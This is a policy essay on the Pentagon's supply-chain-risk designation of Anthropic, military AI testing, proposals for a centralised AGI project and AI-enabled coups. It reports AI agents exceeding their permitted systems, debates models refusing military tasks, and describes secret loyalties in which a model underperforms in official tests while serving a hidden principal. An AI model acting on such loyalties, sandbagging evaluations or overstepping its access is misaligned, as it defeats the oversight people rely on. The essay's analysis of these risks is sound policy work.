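Replacing Claude took time. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that American forces used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The 180 days ran out in early September. That month, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of the classified AI work had moved to other models and the rest should follow by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

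The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first, Section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that a company enforcing its contract in good faith does not fit that definition. She also found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by trying to make a public example of the company.

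The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives do not matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had supposedly refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

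Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at suppliers that might tamper with a product, and pointed out that its history concerns hostile states rather than contractors that openly enforce their own terms. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could apply the majority's reasoning to any of them. Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

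*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the petition for rehearing on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. Unless the court intervenes, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude.

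Outside the Pentagon, the government is expanding its dealings with Anthropic. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that an agreement announced on 27 October gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude. The exclusion has not been complete even inside the Pentagon, where the NSA has experimented with Anthropic's Mythos. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was a separate matter because of its cyber capabilities.

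Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic has described. If he is right, the company was refusing a good deal of ordinary military work, rather than only the marginal uses that Anthropic's account implies.

### The argument on each side

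Voters choose the government, and Congress and the courts can check it, but voters do not choose its software suppliers. A company that makes fighter aircraft does not choose their targets. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing tasks the Pentagon considered part of the contract. If eight suppliers each kept their own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to plan around eight policies.

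Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because, it said, current frontier models were not reliable enough for them and would endanger American troops as well as civilians. The Pentagon should take such a warning seriously, because a developer has usually seen its model fail in more ways than any customer has. But models may become reliable enough as they improve, and the Pentagon can test whether they have.

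The argument for limiting surveillance applies even if the models are reliable. American agencies can buy people's location records from commercial data brokers without the warrant they would generally need to get similar records from a phone company. Analysts reading these records themselves could follow only a few people, but a model could combine the records with social media posts to build files on millions. Terms permitting "any lawful use" would allow this until Congress or a court prohibited it, and the government's own lawyers would often decide in secret what the law permits.

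The Pentagon can reasonably decline to buy a model with restrictions it dislikes, and a company can reasonably refuse to remove them. The Pentagon has a weaker case for punishing that refusal, since it had eight other suppliers for its classified systems within about two months. Its best reply is that contractors might build Claude into military systems even if the Pentagon stopped buying it directly. That is a reason to control which software contractors put into those systems, but it doesn't explain why the president also told civilian agencies to stop using Claude.

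### Contract, statute or the model itself

Suppose an analyst asks a model to list everyone who attended three protests, using location data the government has bought. A contract, an act of Congress or the model's training could each forbid this, but the results would differ considerably.

| | Contract terms | Act of Congress | Restrictions in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The company and the Pentagon, by agreement | Congress, normally with the president's signature | The developer, or anyone else who can retrain the weights |
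| Who can see the change | Usually only the two parties | Everyone, except for classified provisions | The developer; users may notice only when the model refuses |
| How fast | Days to months | Often a year or more | Hours to weeks on the developer's servers, slower on classified networks |
| Whom it binds | One supplier and its customer | The whole department, whichever model it uses | Everyone who uses that version of the model |

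A contract can set precise limits, and the parties can agree on it quickly. But if an analyst breaks those limits on a classified network, the developer may never find out. If the developer does find out, it can end the contract, but the analyst's department can then go to a competitor that accepts all lawful uses. European developers would also depend on contracts, because the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

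A restriction trained into the model applies even when nobody is monitoring its use, but the model usually can't verify who is asking or why. An officer who wants to know whether soldiers' phones reveal the location of their base needs nearly the same analysis as an analyst studying protesters, and the model might refuse them both. The analyst might also get around the restriction by splitting his request into innocent-looking parts. If the government holds the weights, it may be able to remove the restriction with further training.

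NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This seems compatible with restrictions that officials accepted before delivery, but it would rule out new ones that a developer imposed during a war. The rule is reasonable, but it needs a fast way to approve urgent repairs, because a developer may find a dangerous flaw in a model that troops are already using.

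A statute is slower than either of the others, but it applies to every supplier and anyone can read it. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise and stop these systems, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets. The bill would write the directive's review of new weapons into law, so a defence secretary could no longer drop the review on their own. It would forbid using AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing nuclear targets.

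The committee's rules have support from both parties. They largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a related provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in charge of lethal force. In late November negotiators were still working on the final act, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If they drop the rules, Reed could try again next year because he is next in line to chair the committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

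The draft would do less about the protesters, because it is less specific on domestic surveillance than several rival Democratic bills. Congress should fill that gap, because how far the state may watch its citizens is a political decision. A company's terms of service and an official's contract template are not good places to make it. Contracts are better suited to limits based on a particular model's known weaknesses, which a later version may not have.

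### What a model should pass before military use

The amount of testing a model gets should depend on the harm its errors could cause. A model that recommends targets needs more testing than one that summarizes supply reports, because its mistakes can kill civilians rather than just waste a clerk's time. The Pentagon already applies this principle to software. Since 8 September, its developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

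High average accuracy is not enough for choosing targets. Suppose a model scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It correctly flags 95 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. It has then flagged 95 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so more than half of the vehicles it flags are civilian. Testers therefore need to use the mix of targets and bystanders that soldiers will meet.

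Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that an enemy can use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort what a system observes. Tests should therefore also include a separate team that tries to fool the model, feeds it false instructions and looks for hidden triggers in its training. Another test should check whether the model stops on command, behaves safely when it loses contact with its operator and stays within the systems it has permission to use. OpenAI's agents failed to stay within permitted systems when they broke into Hugging Face.

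The officers who use the model are part of the system, so they should take the test too. Testers can mix wrong recommendations in with the right ones and count how many the officers catch. That number will depend heavily on how much time the officers have. US Central Command claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, with help from AI systems, which is at least one every 86 seconds. To spend ten minutes on each target, the command would need at least seven officers checking around the clock, or 21 in eight-hour shifts. It could supply that many, but a commander has to plan for it.

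Rare failures take many trials to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. At 30 trials a day this takes 100 days, and much of the work has to be repeated after a substantial update to the model. A system that keeps learning in the field is even harder to test, because its behaviour can drift from what the testers approved. For lethal uses, the armed forces should freeze the version that passed, even if the developer already sells a better one.

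### What competition does to testing

A government that expects its rival to use a new weapon first has a strong reason to shorten these tests. That fear has some basis in Ukraine, where both sides have reportedly used AI to find targets. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. Operators had directed it to the area, and it used AI to pick its exact target, according to a New York Times investigation cited in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. Ukrainian forces had reportedly used ten AI-controlled drones to find and attack Russian soldiers after the drones lost their communications link. That account comes from a drone developer, who has an interest in making such weapons sound effective.

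Hegseth has argued that war is changing faster than "the process to support it". Testing is part of that process. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its independent test office by two-thirds, while the Senate committee's draft would give that office the job of checking that autonomous systems work against enemies who adapt.

Haste is sometimes justified. A country under invasion may sensibly use an imperfect drone on a front line with no civilians nearby, because the drone it replaces would be jammed and the country's soldiers would die. The same reasoning doesn't extend to target lists for a city or to nuclear warnings, where a single error could do far more harm than a few months' delay. An untested system may also give no advantage if it attacks friendly troops or the enemy learns to fool it. Commanders could have emergency waivers for particular uses, provided the waivers expire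 and someone records the failures, ideally in the register of failures and near misses that the Senate draft proposes.

The Pentagon could also speed up testing without reducing it. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range and standard testing methods, and the range would cost little compared with $46 billion of AI infrastructure. If testers began work while a developer was still training a model, they could find many of its weaknesses before the armed forces built anything that relied on it. An international rule would ease the pressure further, but governments have only begun to agree on what it would cover. In September they agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and they scheduled a UN conference in Geneva for 16 to 20 November to consider what to do next.

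## Private companies, public partnership or a state project

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it couldn't make Anthropic remove the restrictions it had trained into the model. A government that owned the model could have retrained it without anyone's permission. State ownership also appeals to people who worry more about theft or rushed development than about military use. They expect one project to be easier to guard than five, and to have less reason to rush without a domestic competitor. But a government can take over some of a developer's decisions without buying the company, and most of the proposals mix private and public control.

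### Five forms of control

| Form | Who owns the weights | Who commands the staff | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated private developers | The company | The company | The company, once it has met the legal requirements |
| Partnership with security and computing support | The company, perhaps storing them at a government site | The company, with agencies vetting staff who see secrets | The company, within the terms on which it accepted help |
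| Soft nationalisation | The company | The company, though officials influence who may do sensitive work | The company formally, officials increasingly in practice |
| Forced consolidation | A merged company or joint venture, perhaps with a government share | The merged company's managers | Its board, probably with a government veto |
| Centralised project | The state, or a contractor on its behalf | A director the government appoints | The president or officials who answer to him |

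Suppose a lab finishes a model that can disable power grids. The chief executive wants to sell it in three weeks, but officials want three months to repair the grids first. A regulator can impose the delay only if the law allows it, and the company can appeal. In a partnership, officials can threaten to withdraw government guards or chips, but the company may decide to do without them. Under soft nationalisation, the chief executive agrees to an official's request to wait, having seen what the government did to a competitor. After a forced merger, the government's representatives can veto the sale. The director of a centralised project can keep the model secret, and the public may never learn that it exists.

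Soft nationalisation is difficult to recognise because it doesn't begin with a law or a purchase. The United States moved some way towards it in 2026, when the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Officials could defend each step separately, but together the steps gave the government influence over releases without making it responsible for the results. If a release goes wrong, officials can blame the company, which can reply that it had no real choice. This pressure also doesn't secure the model weights, because a lab can comply with every government request about releases and still have poor defences against spies.

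Forced consolidation would need a firmer legal basis. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic alone was worth almost $2 trillion in November, about as much as a year of federal discretionary spending. A merger that gives shareholders a stake in the new company would avoid most of that cost, so proposals for a national project usually involve a partnership.

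### The case for one project

In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls this the Commission's top recommendation. The proposal gave official standing to an idea that people in Silicon Valley had discussed for years.

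Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had popularized the idea a few months earlier. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily. He didn't think the armed forces had to employ the researchers. The companies might work for the Pentagon through contracts, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or through a joint venture with cloud providers.

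Aschenbrenner considers security almost enough to justify a state project. If Chinese intelligence made stealing the model weights its top priority, he argues, a private company probably couldn't prevent the theft without extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that only the state can provide. He also wants a clear chain of command. He thinks it would be reckless to let a chief executive control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he trusts courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders more than the boards of AI labs. But those checks work partly because a ruler needs many people's cooperation, and advanced AI could reduce that need.

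In Aschenbrenner's argument about racing, if one of two competing labs pauses for three months to fix a safety problem, the other can overtake it, so neither wants to pause. A merged project could use three months of its lead over China to fix the problem without losing ground to an American competitor. Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident the government would run the project well. He presents the project mainly as a forecast, and argues that if it is coming anyway, it would be better to start early than in the middle of a crisis. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. That gave him a financial interest in persuading people that AI will advance quickly, though a government takeover could have hurt his investors.

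For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 people to work out what such a project would involve, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and data centre builders. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, so the United States has no real lead until it secures them. Some former NSA officers told them that, on the present course, China would most likely steal a lab's model just before it reached superintelligence, then sabotage the lab's equipment and finish the work itself.

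This argument would be powerful if outsiders could check it, but most of the interviewees are anonymous, Harris and Harris blacked out several passages, and the public record contains very few confirmed thefts of frontier weights. Their more specific warnings are easier to assess. For example, Harris and Harris describe a $20,000 attack that could disable a multibillion-dollar data centre for six months, and say that preventing it would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. An owner should pay for that protection whether or not the country starts a national project.

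Harris and Harris also explain why protecting weights from thieves isn't enough in a race. If saboteurs wreck the only highly secure data centre, its owner must either stop work or move the weights to an ordinary one, where they are easier to steal. Building several secure sites would reduce this danger, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between sites would be too vulnerable to use for a single computing cluster. Keeping the cluster at one site could therefore be the safest option against spies, even though it could also be the most vulnerable to missiles.

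### Who would run it and who would pay

Harris and Harris think that if one department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear secrets. Yet most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that officials could manage frontier research from day to day. Harris and Harris therefore recommend a public–private partnership in which the labs would do the research, while the department would oversee the project at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The department could sponsor a group of federally funded research centres to do the supervising.

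The companies' investors would pay for most of the computing. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Tom's Hardware later reported that the biggest four planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. If the project produced a model that it could sell safely, the original investors would receive the profits. Congress would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Ideally, this money wouldn't expire at the end of the financial year, because a budget dispute could otherwise stop the work.

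This is a sensible way to divide the costs, but it weakens part of the case for centralising. Investors who are paid when the project sells a model will press it to sell sooner, just as they do now. Harris and Harris also mention sharing revenue according to each lab's market value at the time of the merger, and acknowledge that the largest companies might gain too much influence over the rules.

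Their partnership would also, unusually, include offensive operations to disrupt Chinese AI from the start, which they say any version of the project needs to succeed. The project's hackers and spies would try to delay China while its researchers tried to extend the American lead. This could allow more time for safety work, but Chinese leaders would then have good reason to treat the whole project as an attack.

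### What centralising could make worse

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is the most careful general comparison of one project with several. Forethought describes the analysis as a rough note and its conclusion as very uncertain, but its best guess is that centralising development in one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

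Competing labs can check one another. Their researchers have the skill to notice misconduct at a competitor, and each company has a reason to sell its best models widely before another does. A single project could keep its best models for itself and would work more closely with the president's staff. Its designers could require it to sell access to its models, limit its political spending and publish risk reports. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because officials could repeal them once the project had become powerful, whereas a company must always serve its customers to survive.

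Aschenbrenner replies that Americans don't restrain their government's nuclear weapons by giving several companies their own arsenals. That objection is fair if superintelligence resembles a bomb, but it is less convincing for a technology that also runs businesses, does research and advises voters, because a monopoly on it would give its owner power over ordinary life that nuclear weapons never gave anyone.

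Merging the labs into one project could strengthen or weaken security. One project would need fewer security systems and could get the government's best protection. But it would be a much more attractive target, and rivals might attack it earlier, before its defences were ready. Merging also wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of people a spy could recruit, since five labs with 1,000 researchers each might become one project with 6,000. Forethought thinks the government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them, though it notes that its authors are not security experts.

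A merger's effect on the race with China is just as hard to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, and merging the labs' chips brings superintelligence three months closer. If the merger prompts China to centralise too and gain three months, the lead is still six months, and both countries have less time to prepare. The new bureaucracy might also cancel out the American gain. It could also be politically harder to pause a project that the public had supported in order to beat China, even with a comfortable lead.

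The move could also use up some of that lead. Competing teams would have to combine their code, choose between rival designs and accept new managers. Researchers might resign, and rules requiring citizenship would exclude many of those who stayed. An eight-month wait for security clearances would slow the move further, although Harris and Harris recommend quicker private background checks. These delays would do the most harm if the government merged the labs during a crisis.

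Forethought also rejects the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If developing a frontier model costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies can share the market and both profit. The government can meet its security needs through contracts and partnerships with both.

### Would a rival allow it?

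Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, challenge the argument for racing on its own terms. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, they reply, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might use sabotage or force to stop it. MAIM depends on the same logic. Weak security would let Chinese spies steal the research and end the American lead, but strong security would give China more reason to attack.

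Katzke and Futerman conclude that a project meant to protect democracy could end it, because success would bring two more dangers. A system that could defeat China's armed forces could also overwhelm America's if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Even if they did keep it, the few people in charge would have the same decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States.

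They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

The model's conclusion depends heavily on the value of winning alone. Katzke and Futerman set this at only 2 because they think even a winner would probably suffer a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. If a government sets it at 9.5, it will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If the value is above 10, the government prefers to race whatever its rival does. People who expect superintelligence to be controllable and victory to be peaceful will therefore reject the model's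 conclusion without making a logical error.

Katzke and Futerman also show how leaders who recognise the danger could still start a race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own project will escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. But that calculation leaves out the risks of war and a takeover at home. If those add more than ten percentage points to the risk of going ahead, holding back is the better choice.

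Harris and Harris have a strong answer to part of this. Private labs are already trying to build superintelligence, so China may feel threatened even if Washington never starts a project. They also report that no security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia on the subject seriously. They consider the race already under way, citing an announced Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure.

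That investment shows that China wants a large AI industry, but not that it is racing to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race, and they advise the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so. Lohn's testimony that Chinese companies prefer cheap, widely used models is consistent with their view. If they are right, a programme that announced a race to AGI could turn China into the rival it was meant to defeat. A quiet partnership to protect the labs would carry less of that risk, especially if it left out the offensive operations.

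Cooperation has become somewhat more plausible since 2025, because the American and Chinese governments now discuss AI incidents. They have not agreed to limits or inspections. Katzke and Futerman believe that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This would be hard if the same data centre served customers during the day and ran research at night.

Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this possibility, although the group doesn't plan to continue most of the work. Including China might reduce its fear of American dominance, but a project limited to American allies could look to Beijing much like a larger version of the American national project.

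### How far the Manhattan Project is a guide

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. People cite it as proof that a government can gather scientists and money quickly, but the government of the 1940s started from a very different position than a government would today.

| | The atomic bomb | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Mostly in universities, including many refugees from Europe | Mostly in a few companies that pay extremely well |
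| Money | About $2 billion from the government, some tens of billions today | Hundreds of billions a year from private companies |
| Lead | The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, with the help of espionage | Months, on some abilities |
| Customers | One, the government | Businesses and individuals around the world |
| Secrecy | Vice President Truman didn't know about it | Rivals would notice the electricity use and construction |

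In the 1940s, no company was close to building an atomic bomb, so the government had to start the project itself. A government that centralised AI now would take over work that companies already pay for and do well. It would need a better reason than speed, such as security or control over release.

The original Manhattan Project was also less centralised than people often assume. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract, and private companies built and operated the plants that made the bomb material. The project relied partly on immigrants, not all of whom were American citizens. Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, remained an Italian citizen until 1944, so a modern project that admitted only American citizens would be stricter than the original.

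The comparison is most useful as a warning about slow officials. Aschenbrenner recalls that Fermi at first received only $6,000, and that an American committee ignored a British report for months in 1941 before the government began a full-scale effort that December. The physicist Leo Szilard thought official delays had set the work back by at least a year. A year's delay would matter more now, when the lead may be only a few months. A government therefore has good reason to prepare secure buildings and vetted staff in advance, which it can do without deciding to own the labs.

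### What forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour online workshop, held before 2026, to estimate how likely a state-led project is. Eleven of the 26 people invited took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on American AI policy whose backgrounds included the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory.

Participants first estimated the probabilities on their own and then read one another's reasons. They also studied a set of 35 past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final answers. This method, called IDEA, averages the answers instead of requiring the group to agree.

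Forecasters and policy experts estimated the probability that a government-led project will build the first AI that speeds up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that AI appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. The average estimate was 34%, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts 40%.

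| Form of government-led project | Probability | Participants' main reason for it | Participants' main reason against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labs in one consortium | 14% | It uses the whole industry's expertise | Competitors may work badly together |
| One private contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build such a system | The government won't want to pick a winner |
| A government laboratory | 4% | It could hire staff if private AGI research became illegal | It has far fewer chips and experts |
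| A company nationalised during the project | 4% | A disaster might demand quick action | The public and industry would oppose it |
| A company forced by law to build it | 3% | A military rival might move ahead | Public opinion and industry lobbying are against it |

If such a project succeeded, participants gave the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies a 46% chance of controlling it and thought a civilian department was more likely to be in charge. Some expected defence budgets and national security to lead to military or intelligence control, while others cited the Energy Department's supercomputers and the danger of excluding foreign researchers as reasons for civilian control.

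The historical data is of limited help because the share of projects that the government led depends on which past projects one counts. The government led 78% of very expensive projects, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects and 57% of important technologies with both helpful and harmful uses. But it led only 40% of technologies that spread through the whole economy and 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting the groups equally gave an estimate of 59%, with a range of 21% to 88%. Eight participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but most didn't change them much.

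With only 11 participants, one person changing an answer from 10% to 60% would move the average by about 4.5 percentage points, so the participants' wide ranges are more informative than the exact figure of 34%. The figure is also a poor guide to the chance of soft nationalisation. The definition excludes cases where a president could halt a company's training run but never acquired the model, or took the model only after the company had finished it. Strong government control is therefore more likely than a project that meets the definition.

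### Which safeguards need one project

Supporters of a centralised project have proposed many safeguards for it, and separate companies could adopt most of them.

| Safeguard | Could separate companies have it? | What one project would change |
|---|---|---|
| Secure buildings, vetted staff and government attack tests | Yes, with public help or a legal requirement | Fewer sites to build and guard, but greater losses if one fails |
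| Several people approve major decisions, and nobody uses the most persuasive models alone | Yes | Very little |
| Researchers speak directly to overseers and must report problems | Yes, if the law protects them | Overseers could work inside a single organisation |
| Someone outside the project can stop it after a breach or failed safety test | Yes, if a regulator has that power | One order would stop all the work |
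| The Senate confirms the leaders | Only the regulators | Senators could question the person in command |
| All developers slow down together | Yes, if one rule binds them all | No domestic competitor could break ranks |
| Labs combine their chips for safety research | Only if they agree or the law requires it | The director could assign the chips |

Securing several labs may be affordable, though the cost is a reasonable objection. If each lab needed $30 billion for SL5 facilities, which fits Nevo's estimate, protecting five would cost $150 billion, about a fifth of what the four largest cloud companies planned to spend in 2026. Skilled guards, inspectors and counter-intelligence officers may be harder to find than the money, so the government might have to protect the two or three most capable labs first.

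The strongest reason to merge labs is that they could slow down together, but a law could achieve much the same. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve any attempt to train a significantly more capable model. If the body found a dangerous fault in one lab's model, it could tell every lab to wait, so none would fall behind the others. Congress would have to give the body inspectors and the power to impose real penalties, but that would be less disruptive than merging the companies.

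A government that still chose a single project could give it a narrow job. Forethought proposes that the project do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve some competition, though the project would keep its strongest model and could later refuse to share. A similar rule could require a private company with a large lead to sell competitors the weights of models that used a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power also counts improvements in algorithms. The sales would limit the company's lead, but thieves could then steal the weights from any of the buyers as well.

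Sharing chips for safety research is the hardest of these measures to arrange between competitors, but it doesn't require a full merger. If five labs of equal size each lent 10% of their chips to a joint safety team, the team would have half of one lab's total computing power. The labs could keep their own products, managers and training secrets, and the team could test models from all five.

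## The risk that government involvement is abused

A government that guards the labs, tests their models and gives those models to its armed forces gains power it could use against its own citizens, whoever owns the labs. Until now, rulers have needed other people's help to use such power. A president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to block the streets, officials to sign orders and analysts to identify opponents, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist.

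In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and the special forces commander later said he had not carried out an order to drag members out of the chamber. Within three hours, 190 members had voted to end martial law. If drones that obeyed only the president had surrounded the building, the vote might not have happened.

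### Three ways AI could make a coup easier

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the fullest account of how this could happen. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely had one, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Some plotters needed only a few battalions, as long as they could stop the rest of the army from intervening, so a country could be at risk long before it had automated all its forces.

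One of the three risk factors Forethought describes is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking that military robots obey him sounds reasonable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials hurriedly buy military robots during a crisis. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but doesn't settle which comes first, so they carry out some of his illegal orders. A president could create a similar risk in civilian offices by replacing the staff of an electoral commission with AI systems that put his instructions first.

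A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Forethought thinks the head of a leading lab is the person most likely to create one. Once AI systems had replaced most of the lab's engineers, the lab head could order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. The armed forces might test a model carefully before buying it and still miss a loyalty that began years earlier.

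The last risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. A few executives or officials could keep the best models for themselves, citing security. They could use those models to hack military systems, design weapons without human engineers who might report them, or find legal ways to dismantle checks on their power. If AI were doing most AI research, even a few months' delay in sharing a model could leave everyone else far behind.

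These factors make one another worse. Someone with exclusive access could give a model a secret loyalty that nobody else had the skill to detect, and the model could then perform badly in official tests while using its full abilities for whoever it was loyal to. Foreign states are a danger too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that hacking an automated army could give an enemy control of its weapons, whereas most attacks can only destroy them.

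### How security measures can add to the danger

Secrecy meant to protect research can also hide misuse. A compartment that keeps a training method from spies also keeps it from colleagues who might object to how the lab uses it. If a director chooses the ten people who work on a model inside a sealed building, there may be nobody inside who would report him if he misused it. Vetting can become a test of political loyalty. The government's early access to covered models also gives a few officials abilities that most of Congress lacks.

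A centralised project would narrow access further. Forethought warns that there might then be no other developer with the expertise to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and no rival models of similar ability to monitor them in use. If every department and military unit relied on the same project, one hidden flaw could affect them all.

Deploying AI in the military could give a plotter the force needed to seize power. Without that deployment, even a plotter with an excellent model would have to persuade soldiers or build weapons in secret. NSPM-11 requires companies to get official approval before disabling systems that troops depend on, so a developer couldn't switch off a system that a president was misusing without that approval.

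Weaker security would not solve this, because an outsider who can steal a model may also be able to plant a loyalty in it. Forethought recommends strong security that applies to senior executives as well as junior staff. A rule that two people must approve any change to the model weights guards against both a spy and a chief executive, provided the chief executive can't waive it.

### The safeguards

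| Safeguard | Who would have to agree | How a determined executive could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | The developer, and the department that buys the system or Congress | Have the model retrained, or get a friendly lawyer to call the order legal |
| Approval by several people | The defence secretary; Congress, to make the rule last | Dismiss those who refuse and appoint loyal replacements |
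| Tamper-proof logs | Whoever runs the system, and an outside body that keeps a copy | Use another system that keeps no log, or classify the log so that few can read it |
| Audits for secret loyalties | The developer, which has to open its models and records | Restrict the auditors, or change the model after they leave |
| Access for legislatures and courts | Congress and normally the president, by law | Tell only a few people and forbid them to consult experts |
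| Protected whistleblowers | Congress; a lab could also promise protection in its contracts | Delay complaints, or replace potential witnesses with AI |
| Several suppliers | The Pentagon, or Congress through its control of spending | Give the most important work to one favoured supplier |

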